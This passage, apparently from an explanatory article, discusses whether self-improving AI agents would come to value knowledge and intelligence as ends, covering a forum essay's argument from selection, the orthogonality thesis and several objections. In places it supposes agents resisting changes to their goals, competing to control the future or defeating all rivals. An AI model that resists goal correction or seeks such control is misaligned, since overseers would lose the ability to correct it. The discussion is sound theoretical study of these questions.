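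They also point out that a language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while people use it. Any taste for knowledge would therefore have to come from training, or from a memory that the agent carries from one task to the next. Amayuelas and colleagues caution that when a system does the relevant computation internally, failing to demonstrate curiosity doesn't prove that it is absent.

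### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, draws on the philosopher Nick Land. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant mind devoted to making paperclips is possible, and that intelligence doesn't bring kindness. But he or she claims that when self-improving agents compete, those whose goals directly include becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding more of the world will have an advantage.

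One reason is that a goal such as making paperclips takes effort to maintain. Whenever the agent's understanding of physics changes, it has to work out again what counts as a paperclip. It also has to resist changes to its goals that would make it more adaptable, and to hold off rivals that don't have these burdens. Another reason is evolutionary. Intelligence is useful in many ways of life, unlike a claw, which is useful in one, and lumpenspace writes that "what begin as means under selection harden into ends". On this account, the urge that once led to exploring the next valley now leads to mapping the cosmic microwave background. In the discussion that followed, lumpenspace went further, saying that the distinction between instrumental and terminal values breaks down at the limit.

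Selection acts on what agents do. Agents that love knowledge for its own sake and "calculators", which seek it only as a means, act differently only when one of them misjudges what knowledge is useful. Suppose a population of each starts at the same size and would double every generation if it made no mistakes. If useless inquiries make each new generation of knowledge lovers 1 per cent smaller than it would have been, they will be 37 per cent as numerous as the calculators after 100 generations. But if the calculators also lose 2 per cent per generation by missing discoveries they couldn't foresee, they will be 36 per cent as numerous as the knowledge lovers. Selection therefore favours a built-in love of knowledge while agents estimate its usefulness poorly, and calculation once they estimate it well. Highly capable agents should make better estimates.

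Lumpenspace replies that a goal also has to survive reflection and surprises that nobody can foresee. That may be true, but the essay doesn't estimate how much effort it would take to maintain a goal such as making paperclips. The effort might be tiny compared with everything else a superintelligence does.

Readers also objected that thinking uses energy, so selection may remove any intelligence that doesn't make up for what it uses. Simple machines that copy themselves quickly might also consume everything first. Ants, for example, are simple and very successful. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Defenders of the essay added that intelligence makes up for the energy it uses by finding new resources.

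The essay also calls it contradictory that an agent could conquer the world without noticing that its goal was an accident of training. One reader replied that the agent would notice but not care. People know that love for their children evolved because it helped to spread genes, and they still love their children.

Another possibility, which Lumpenspace calls the real crux, is that one agent defeats all its rivals early and then keeps its original goal because it no longer faces competition. Lumpenspace answers that such an agent would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. These tasks give it a reason to stay intelligent, but only as a means of keeping control.

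Lehman and Stanley studied computer searches that look for novelty instead of pursuing an objective. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov raises a related challenge by asking whether such searches would reliably outcompete agents with stable goals. A commenter replies that an agent with a stable goal would seek novelty too, because it can expect learning to increase its power. The commenter adds that Lehman and Stanley's searches can't plan far ahead. Like the bird, they may need novelty as a substitute for planning.

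### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about λ, the value of otherwise useless information, as an agent becomes more capable.

| View | What happens to λ | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose by their present goals | Stays at zero if it began there | A capable agent with no taste for knowledge gives itself one, although this doesn't serve its other goals |
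| Training leaves means behind as ends | Stays above zero, in whatever form training gave it | Agents abandon useless inquiries as soon as they can recognise them |
| Selection hardens means into ends | Rises as other goals lose ground | Agents with narrow goals keep them and win in complex environments |

The first two rows are compatible, because an agent might choose to protect a taste it acquired in training. No experiment described here measures λ in a single agent as it becomes more capable, so the evidence doesn't yet show which prediction is right.

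The answer matters for the claim that intelligence brings its own final goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states the opposing view, that an agent of any intelligence could pursue any goal. A stronger form adds that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way.

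A taste for knowledge left over from training wouldn't contradict this thesis, since different training could have left a different taste. The selection argument is about which agents would survive competition, so it doesn't show that other agents are impossible. If it is right, many of the survivors will have greater intelligence as a final goal, but they will have it because of competition as well as intelligence. That goal might require a great deal of knowledge, but not knowledge of everything.

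Soares and Yudkowsky discuss curiosity because people cite it, along with a sense of beauty and fairness, as a reason to expect a superintelligence to treat humans well. Lumpenspace agrees with them that a drive towards greater intelligence would not assure this.
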